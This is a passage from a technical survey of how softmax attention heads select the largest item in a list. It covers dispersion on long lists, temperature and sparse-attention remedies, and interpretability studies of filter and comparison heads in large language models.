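With 200 items, each number appears about three times on average, so the maximum quite often appears once while the number below it appears at least four times. With 1,000 items, each number appears about 16 times, and such lopsided counts are rare. These figures assume perfect copying and the same slope at every length. They show that a head could look better when tested on long random lists than on lists of medium length.

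Any softmax head fails on an unfavourable list that is long enough. Veličković and colleagues consider one copy of a larger number among *n* − 1 copies of a smaller one. If the weight on the larger number keeps shrinking towards zero as *n* grows, even more slowly than the other weights, it eventually falls below the computer's rounding precision. The head's output is then the same as for a list containing only the smaller number. The two lists have different maxima, so the model must get at least one of them wrong, even if a powerful neural network reads the head's output.

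A softmax head with a fixed temperature therefore can't find the maximum of every list at every length, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will make many mistakes on typical lists.

### Near-ties in max retrieval

The trained models in the retrieval experiments made many mistakes on typical lists, and the task's design helps explain why. The values are real numbers, so the maximum almost never has an exact duplicate, but the second-highest value tends to get closer to it as the list grows. The average gap between the two is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096.

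If the score rises at a rate of *L* per unit of value near the top of the range, the maximum in a long list of *n* items gets a weight of roughly *L*/*n*. When *L* is 10 and the list has 4,096 items, this is about 0.002. The remaining weight goes mostly to items just below the maximum, whose labels are unrelated to the right answer, so the head's output becomes a blend of all ten classes.

Li and colleagues analyze the same process through the head's output. They prove that for random draws from a finite vocabulary, the variance of the output across lists approaches zero as the lists get longer, provided the value vectors average zero. This is harmless for random lists in max-of-k, because nearly every long list contains a 63, so the right answer hardly varies either. In max retrieval, all ten classes stay equally likely at any length, so an output that barely changes can't indicate the right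 one. The final network also receives outputs that are less spread out than those it was trained on.

The retrieval results are therefore good evidence that trained heads fail when they must separate increasingly close values, but weaker evidence about max-of-k with 64 whole numbers, where the gap between neighbouring values never shrinks.

### Adapting the temperature to the weights

Lowering the temperature sharpens the weights, but setting it to zero in a trained model can reduce accuracy. The head sometimes gives its highest score to the wrong item, and hard attention would then ignore the right one completely. Veličković and colleagues looked for a compromise. They collected lists on which the maximum didn't get the highest score and found the temperature that gave it the most weight on each. They then fitted a formula that predicts this temperature from the entropy of the weights, a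 measure of how widely the attention is spread:

$$\theta\approx\frac{1}{-1.791+4.917H-2.3H^2+0.481H^3-0.037H^4}$$

The model applies this correction when it runs, without further training, and never raises the temperature above 1. For entropies *H* between 2 and 5, the formula gives temperatures between about 0.41 and 0.48, so every score slightly more than doubles.

Accuracy rose from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent at 1,024 items, and from 22.6 to 24.9 per cent at 4,096. Both gains are statistically significant but small. With the published coefficients, the formula returns to a temperature of about 1 when the entropy is near 6, equivalent to equal attention to roughly 400 items. The correction may therefore do little on the lists where attention is most diffuse. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it. The temperature has a floor, so the bound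 holds with a larger effective span.

The gain was larger in the models of Li and colleagues, where accuracy at 4,096 items rose from 44.2 to 54.2 per cent. They also tried layer normalisation on the head's output, which rescales the output so that its spread stays similar at every list length. This raised accuracy to 49.2 per cent alone and 58.9 per cent with adaptive temperature. Normalisation gives the final network inputs closer to those it was trained on, but it can't recover information lost in the weighted average.

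The formula can't simply be added to larger models after training, partly because a number may occupy several tokens, so attending to a single token is no longer the goal. Veličković and colleagues instead built the correction into Gemma 2B, a language model with many heads, while fine-tuning it on 30 algorithmic tasks. The corrected model did better than one with ordinary softmax on nearly all of them. The tasks cover algorithms in general, so the result doesn't isolate the selection of a maximum.

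### Letting the temperature depend on length

The theorem assumes a fixed temperature, but the temperature can vary. Yang and colleagues use a falling temperature to prove that soft attention can imitate hard attention. They list lowering the temperature as one of four ways around Hahn's earlier limit, along with rounding, layer normalisation in its original form, and position vectors that grow without bound.

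Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by *s* ln *n*, where *s* is a learned number for each head. The form came from an experiment. Nakanishi let a language model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each context length, and the learned multipliers grew roughly with the logarithm of the length. If the top score leads every other score by at least *g*, its weight is at least

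$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-sg}}$$

This approaches 1 as the list grows if *sg* is greater than 1. If all the scores lie within 1/*s* of one another, the largest weight approaches 0 instead.

Max-of-k with whole numbers suits this method well. A slope of ln(*n* − 1) guarantees the right token in every list, and a head with *sg* = 1 between neighbouring numbers has a slope of ln *n*, which is just enough at every length. The slope learned on lists of four, 1.236, corresponds to *sg* = 0.89, slightly below 1. With logarithmic scaling, the idealised head would therefore be guaranteed to select the right token only in lists of up to five. On random lists of 200, however, one copy of the maximum would outweigh 112 copies of the number below it, and the 6 per cent error rate would almost disappear.

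Max retrieval is a less favourable case because the gap *g* between the highest values shrinks like 1/*n*, much faster than the logarithm grows, so no fixed *s* can keep *sg* above 1. Veličković and colleagues also point out that scaling by length alone does not adjust for how sharp the scores already are.

### Giving some items no weight at all

Sparse alternatives to softmax can set weights to exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, tested a family of them called α-entmax:

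$$w_i=\big[(\alpha-1)s_i-c\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero, and the threshold *c* is chosen so that the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax, and larger values of α make the weights sparser. Adding an item with a low enough score leaves the existing weights unchanged, which is impossible with softmax.

For whole numbers, this could solve the problem. If the top score leads the next by at least 1/(α − 1), the maximum gets all the weight, shared equally among any copies. A slope of 1 is therefore enough with α = 2, while α = 1.5 requires a slope of at least 2. With α = 2, an idealised head with the slope that Gross and colleagues measured would match averaging hard attention, however many 7s surrounded an 8. Any neighbouring numbers whose scores differed by less than 1 could still split the weight, and nobody has reported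 trying this on Gross and colleagues' models.

The benefit is smaller with real-valued items. Suppose the scores of 4,096 evenly spaced items rise linearly by 10 from the lowest to the highest. Softmax gives the maximum a weight of about 0.002. With α = 2, the maximum gets about 0.07, and roughly 28 items share all the weight. That number still grows in proportion to the square root of the list's length.

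Vasylenko and colleagues compared these methods on max retrieval, using the data and the one-head architecture of Veličković and colleagues. They also tried top-2 attention, which keeps only the two highest scores, and a version of entmax that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with a power of ln *n*. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 16 items | 256 items | 1,024 items | 4,096 items |
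|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, usual scaling | 99.2 | 86.7 | 54.4 | 24.1 |
| Softmax, fixed temperature of 0.0004 | 99.2 | 89.4 | 71.4 | 43.4 |
| Logarithmic scaling | 99.4 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 44.7 |
| Top-2 | 99.4 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 48.3 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 | 65.1 | 36.8 |
| Entmax, α = 16 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 82.8 | 53.4 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5, scores scaled with (ln *n*)³ | 99.6 | 96.0 | 85.9 | 62.7 |

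Each row reports the best of several training runs, with three random seeds and various learning rates, so comparing rows is reasonably fair, though gaps of a few points could be luck. Comparing the 62.7 per cent with the 24.9 per cent for adaptive temperature would be unfair, because the latter is an average over ten seeds.

Logarithmic scaling did barely better at 4,096 items than a very low fixed temperature. A model can in principle undo any fixed temperature by rescaling its weights, so the low temperature must have helped by changing the solution that training reached. On this task, much of the gain attributed to length-dependent scaling may therefore come from sharper scores in general. Sparsity helps up to a point, but at α = 64 accuracy at 4,096 items fell back to 28.1 per cent, probably because attention weights that are almost all-or-nothing provide very little training signal.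 The power of the logarithm also had an optimum, and raising it from three to four reduced accuracy to 45.9 per cent.

Tests on other kinds of retrieval are more encouraging. In passkey retrieval, a language model has to find a code hidden in a long text. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that logarithmic scaling improved retrieval for almost every way of encoding position. *EntmaxKV* (2026) found that models with entmax retrieved the code perfectly at several times their training length, even when they read only a small part of the stored text. Unlike the highest of many random values, a hidden code can keep a constant lead in score as the text grows, because it differs clearly from its surroundings.

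### What a head has learned at its training lengths

The definition of a universal head covers every value and every position, but not every length. A head can be universal over every list it saw in training, or every list its model accepts, and still not implement the mathematical maximum function, which is defined for lists of any finite length. High accuracy at the training lengths doesn't show whether it does.

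The slope measured from the weights is 1.236, which makes the idealised head safe in the worst case only on lists of up to four, the length Gross and colleagues trained on. Training on lists of four gives a model little reason to learn a much steeper slope, because worse lists never occur. We should therefore expect heads trained this way to work only up to a limited list length, and the slope gives a first estimate of that length.

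The claim that a head "computes the maximum" therefore needs to specify the list length, and the temperature rule if the model has one. With logarithmic scaling and a large enough slope, the claim could hold for whole numbers at any length. It would then describe the head together with an externally supplied multiplier, not just the learned weights.

### Would several heads help?

All the max-retrieval experiments described here used one head. Li and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to models with several heads, and none of the experiments tests whether such models would stay accurate on longer lists than a one-head model.

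Adding heads doesn't avoid the dispersion theorem, because the theorem applies to each softmax head separately. Exact copies of a head wouldn't help, because if four 7s outweigh one 8 in one head, they do so in every copy, and adding the outputs leaves the comparison unchanged. Heads with different small irregularities in their scores might do better, since their errors on near-ties could partly cancel.

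A partition has a clearer advantage. Suppose a head's scores can span at most 78, as in the one-head models. A head that only has to order the numbers from 32 to 63 can give all the smaller numbers the same lowest score and use its whole range for 32 steps. Its slope can then be about 2.4 instead of 1.236, and one copy of the maximum can outweigh 11 copies of the number below it. If a second head ordered the numbers from 0 to 31 equally steeply, and the first wrote about twice as strongly to the logits, the pair would select the maximum from every list of up to 12 numbers instead of four. Each doubling of the slope roughly squares the number of copies that the maximum can outweigh, so training on longer lists might lead a model with spare heads to form a partition. Training the same multi-head architecture on lists of four, ten and 100 numbers would show whether it does.

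## Do large language models have such a head?

Nobody appears to have isolated an attention head in a large language model that selects the largest number from a list. Research suggests that these models compare two numbers at least partly with MLPs. The closest match to the toy mechanism is a group of heads that pick out list items meeting a criterion, such as being a fruit, but the study that found them didn't test whether they can select the largest or smallest item. Another study, in which models had to give the largest of four numbers, found heads that affect the answer but didn't establish what those heads compute.

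### How language models compare two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues studied prompts that ask for the larger of two numbers. They identified 12 neurons that make the comparison, six in each of the MLPs at layers 14 and 15. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Copying the part that encodes the two numbers could make the model answer with the smaller one, but this was much less effective when they froze the 12 neurons. A single direction in the activations at layer 15 controls which number the model gives.

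A model that compared numbers this way would need several comparisons in a row for a list of five. It might use a different method for longer lists, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Other work uses the "greater-than" task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. *Beyond Patching* (2026) traces this ability to two attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and to five heads and an MLP component in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The MLP component also helps Pythia match verbs to their subjects, so it isn't specific to numbers. *Beyond Components* (2025) breaks down the attention scores of three GPT-2 heads and finds several components that attend strongly to the starting year.

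The heads only have to find the one relevant number in the prompt, and the model must then favour every larger ending. This attention is easy to mistake for selecting a maximum, but the task never requires choosing the largest of several numbers.

### Heads that filter a list

Sen Sharma and colleagues studied how models pick items out of a list, mainly in Llama-70B. In one prompt, they list a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and ask for the fruit. Some heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to the peach. The team tested what directs this attention.

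1. They ran the model on a prompt that asks for a fruit and recorded a head's query at the last token.
2. They ran it on a different list with a question about vehicles, and replaced the head's query with the recorded one.
3. The head now attended to the fruit in the new list instead of the vehicle.

The query might have contained the answer "peach" rather than the criterion "fruit". To check, the team recorded queries from lists that contained no correct answer. The model still chose the item that met the transplanted criterion in 80 per cent of cases.

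Replacing the query of one head often failed to change the model's answer, because other heads compensated. The team therefore trained a mask to find a small set of heads that could change the answer together. The set for picking one item by type has 79 heads, about 1.5 per cent of the total. The strongest head raised the target's logit by 3.5 on its own and the next strongest by 1.4, compared with about 9 for the whole set. So even this simpler form of selection depends on many heads, though it isn't clear how far they duplicate one another.

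The table shows how often the transplanted queries made the model choose the intended item. The team located the heads using object type as the criterion, then tested the same heads on other criteria.

| Criterion | Llama-70B (per cent) | Gemma-27B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Person's profession | 83.6 | 77.0 |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6 | 41.0 |
| Person's nationality | 50.4 | 30.5 |
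| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The criterion transfers well between lists and formats. In Gemma-27B, success rates stayed between 76 and 85 per cent when the team moved queries among English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and changing from a single line to bullet points made little difference. Llama-70B still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when the list contained seven wrong items.

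Transfer between tasks was less consistent. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a set of heads for each of six tasks. They then removed each set by restricting its heads so that the last token could take information only from the start token. The accuracies below are for prompts that Llama-70B normally answers correctly.

| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without them (per cent) | Accuracy without random heads (per cent) |
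|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5 | 99.6 |
| Pick it by its letter | 45 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1 | 97.3 |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2 | 99.4 |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

The four selection tasks rely heavily on filter heads and share many of them, while counting and checking for a match mostly don't need them. The criterion transferred poorly from the "first match" and "last match" tasks to other tasks, perhaps because the queries in those two tasks mix the criterion with the instruction about order.

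### Why the largest item is different

Whether an item is a fruit depends only on that item, but whether a number is the largest also depends on the rest of the list. In the list 12, 30, 45, 51, the numbers above 40 are 45 and 51. If 60 is added, both are still above 40, but 51 is no longer the maximum.

A filter head can work with two scores, one for items that match and one for those that don't. A head that selects the maximum needs scores that rise with the numbers across their whole range. It still scores each number separately, because the softmax compares the scores. So a filter head could in principle find the largest number if its query meant "large" and the keys encoded size.

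None of the six tasks tests this. The "first match" and "last match" tasks involve comparing items, but by position. The filter heads may find all the buildings in a list while another component selects the first.

Sen Sharma and colleagues report that filter heads don't show their usual attention pattern on some tasks, including those involving alphabetical order. These are the closest case to finding a maximum, because finding the alphabetically first word means finding a minimum. This is weak evidence about numbers, because the paper includes only individual examples and the heads seem to rely on an item's meaning rather than its spelling. The model may represent a number's size as part of its meaning.

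### When the model judges items early

Filter heads matter much less when the question comes before the list. In Gemma-27B, transplanting queries between two question-first prompts worked only 5.5 per cent of the time. The model can check each item against the question as it processes the list and store the result in that item's activations. At the end it only has to look up which item matched.

Sen Sharma and colleagues erased any stored verdicts in Llama-70B by replacing each item's activations with those from neutral text containing the same word. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent when the question came first, but stayed at 96 per cent when it came last. They also gave a single wrong item a positive verdict, while patching the last two tokens from a prompt with another question. When the question came first and the patch was at an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose that item.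 The filter heads remain partly active in these prompts, so the model uses both methods in parallel.

A model can't mark an item as "largest" in quite the same way, because it processes each item without access to later ones. At the 45 in 12, 30, 45, 51, it can record at most that 45 is the largest so far. Such marks would still be useful, because the last marked item is always the maximum. In 12, 51, 30, 45, the model would mark 12 and 51, and a head that attended to the last marked item would find 51 without comparing any sizes.

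No experiment has shown that language models do this. But the final head's attention would look exactly like that of a head that selects the maximum, so an attention plot couldn't distinguish the two, though erasing the marks might.

### Necessary, decodable and reversible, yet not transferable

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions in five areas, including comparison. Some of the comparison prompts list four numbers and ask for the largest. Others ask for the smallest, the middle, the closest or the farthest. The published results combine all five kinds of comparison, and there are only 25 comparison prompts, so the results provide little evidence about finding the largest number alone.

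The title refers to four kinds of evidence. A head is necessary if removing it harms the model's answers. It is decodable if a simple classifier can tell from its activations what the prompt asks for. It is reversible if restoring its original activations in the same prompt repairs the damage. It is transferable if moving its activations into a prompt with a different question makes the model carry out the original computation. Quirke found heads that passed the first three tests, but none that clearly passed the fourth.

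One example is an early head in the Qwen model that matters for adding and subtracting times. Restoring its activations while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it. Copying its activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but activations from another subtraction prompt raised that of the corresponding answer by 1.34. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

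The comparison results are similar.

| Result on comparison prompts | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-probability of the right answer without five selected heads | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Largest fall in any other area | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Head tested individually | layer 8, head 11 | layer 8, head 1 |
| Damage repaired by restoring that head during the prompt | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Effect of transfer on the source prompt's answer | −0.21 | +0.13 |
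| Prompts where transfer changed the top answer | none | 4.6 per cent |

Removing the five heads roughly halved the probability of the right answer. In Mistral, removing the strongest head alone lowered it by only about 0.18, so the effect isn't concentrated in that head. The head's effect under transfer wasn't specific either, because the source answer gained 0.24 relative to the right answer but gained 0.28 in a control where both prompts asked the same kind of question.

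The Mistral head also had little information to transfer. The activations of the five heads together predicted a prompt's area 91 per cent of the time, but those of the strongest head alone predicted the type of comparison only 4 per cent of the time. Guessing among the five equally common types would be right 20 per cent of the time.

Failing the transfer test isn't evidence against a maximum-selecting head, because the heads in the toy models would fail it too. Such a head outputs the largest number, not an instruction to find it. If we moved its output into a prompt for the smallest number, it would promote the largest number from the original prompt. The output from any other prompt with that answer would do the same, so under Quirke's controls, the effect would count as a transferred answer, not a transferred computation.

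When Quirke moved the activations of two of the Llama heads between prompts with the same four numbers and opposite questions, the source prompt's answer became no more likely. It therefore seems unlikely that either head writes the selected number. The other three Llama heads are better candidates because they matter mainly when the model produces its answer, but Quirke reports no transfer results for them on comparison prompts.

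In Qwen, part of another head's activation carries information about choosing from ordered items, whether they are numbers, letters, dates or times. Adding this signal at a later layer raised the probability of the source answer by about a quarter, but the probability moved about as much in controls with the same answer. Adding the signal changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model was close to undecided.

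Quirke doesn't claim that transferable states are absent. The full test covers only attention heads and only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and area. The method can detect some such states. A direction calculated from worked examples raised success from 27 to 80 per cent on comparison prompts that left the question open, but it never overrode an explicit question.

These findings don't contradict the work on filter heads, because Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced queries, which carry the criterion, while Quirke moved the heads' outputs.

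### Explanations that fit only some inputs

An explanation of how a head works on one kind of prompt may fail on another. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. They found "correct letter" heads that attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and copy it. These heads use information in their queries that earlier heads gather about which answer is right.

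Lieberum and colleagues compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without reducing performance. The compressed keys formed four clusters, one for each letter, which suggested that they encode "first item", "second item" and so on. The team tested this by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers | Little effect |
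| Random letters in place of A, B, C and D | The heads recover a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 in place of letters | The heads apparently don't contribute |

The heads therefore encode something about an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. The failure with numbers is harder to interpret because the whole model did badly on those prompts. Even so, a head that appeared to rank numbers in one prompt format could behave differently in another.

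A head may also do unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for viewing what a head does across many texts, and applies it to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that one of the model's heads helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. The tool showed that this head also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours.

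Even among years, the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 but, unexpectedly, not for 1987 to 1999. Individual examples did not reveal this, and the team found it only by trying every year in a fixed prompt. A claim that a head selects the maximum for every value would need the same kind of check.

Another head in the model selects an item in a way that can look like comparing items. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one city is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The country's query gives low scores to its own cities, so the head doesn't need to compare the cities with one another.

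Their main method examines one attended token at a time. They note that it would miss any rule that depends on competition between keys, such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". Selecting a maximum is such a rule, so the method could overlook it.

### Which toy-model results carry over

Some of the earlier results, including the hand-built head's method and dispersion on long lists, follow from the attention formula and apply to heads of any size. Filter heads are good evidence that large models use queries and keys to select items from a list. What these heads write is less certain, but when Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted their outputs, the results suggested that the outputs contain both the selected item and its position.

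Results from the toy models don't show whether a language model compares numbers through attention scores. Unlike most of the toy models, a language model has MLPs and many layers, so it can compare some numbers before the final selection or use several methods at once.

The toy results also depend on each number being a single token. If a model keeps 999 whole but splits 1001 into 1 and 001, the way Claude Haiku 3.5 splits years, a head that ranked individual tokens by size would select 999 over 1001. To avoid this, earlier layers would first have to combine the parts of 1001, as in the two-digit task.

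We also can't infer that a language model would have a head dedicated to this purpose. A max-of-k model is trained only to find the largest number in a list, which is probably a tiny part of what a language model learns. Luger and colleagues make the same argument about multiple-choice questions. The head they examined for that task also helped the model repeat relevant content in many other settings.

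A more direct test would combine the method used for filter heads with Quirke's prompts. Researchers could record query vectors from "Which number is the largest?", transplant them into "Which number is the smallest?" with a different list, and see whether the model chooses the largest number in that list. Repeating this for one head at a time, with the maximum at every value and position, would show whether any single head is enough.
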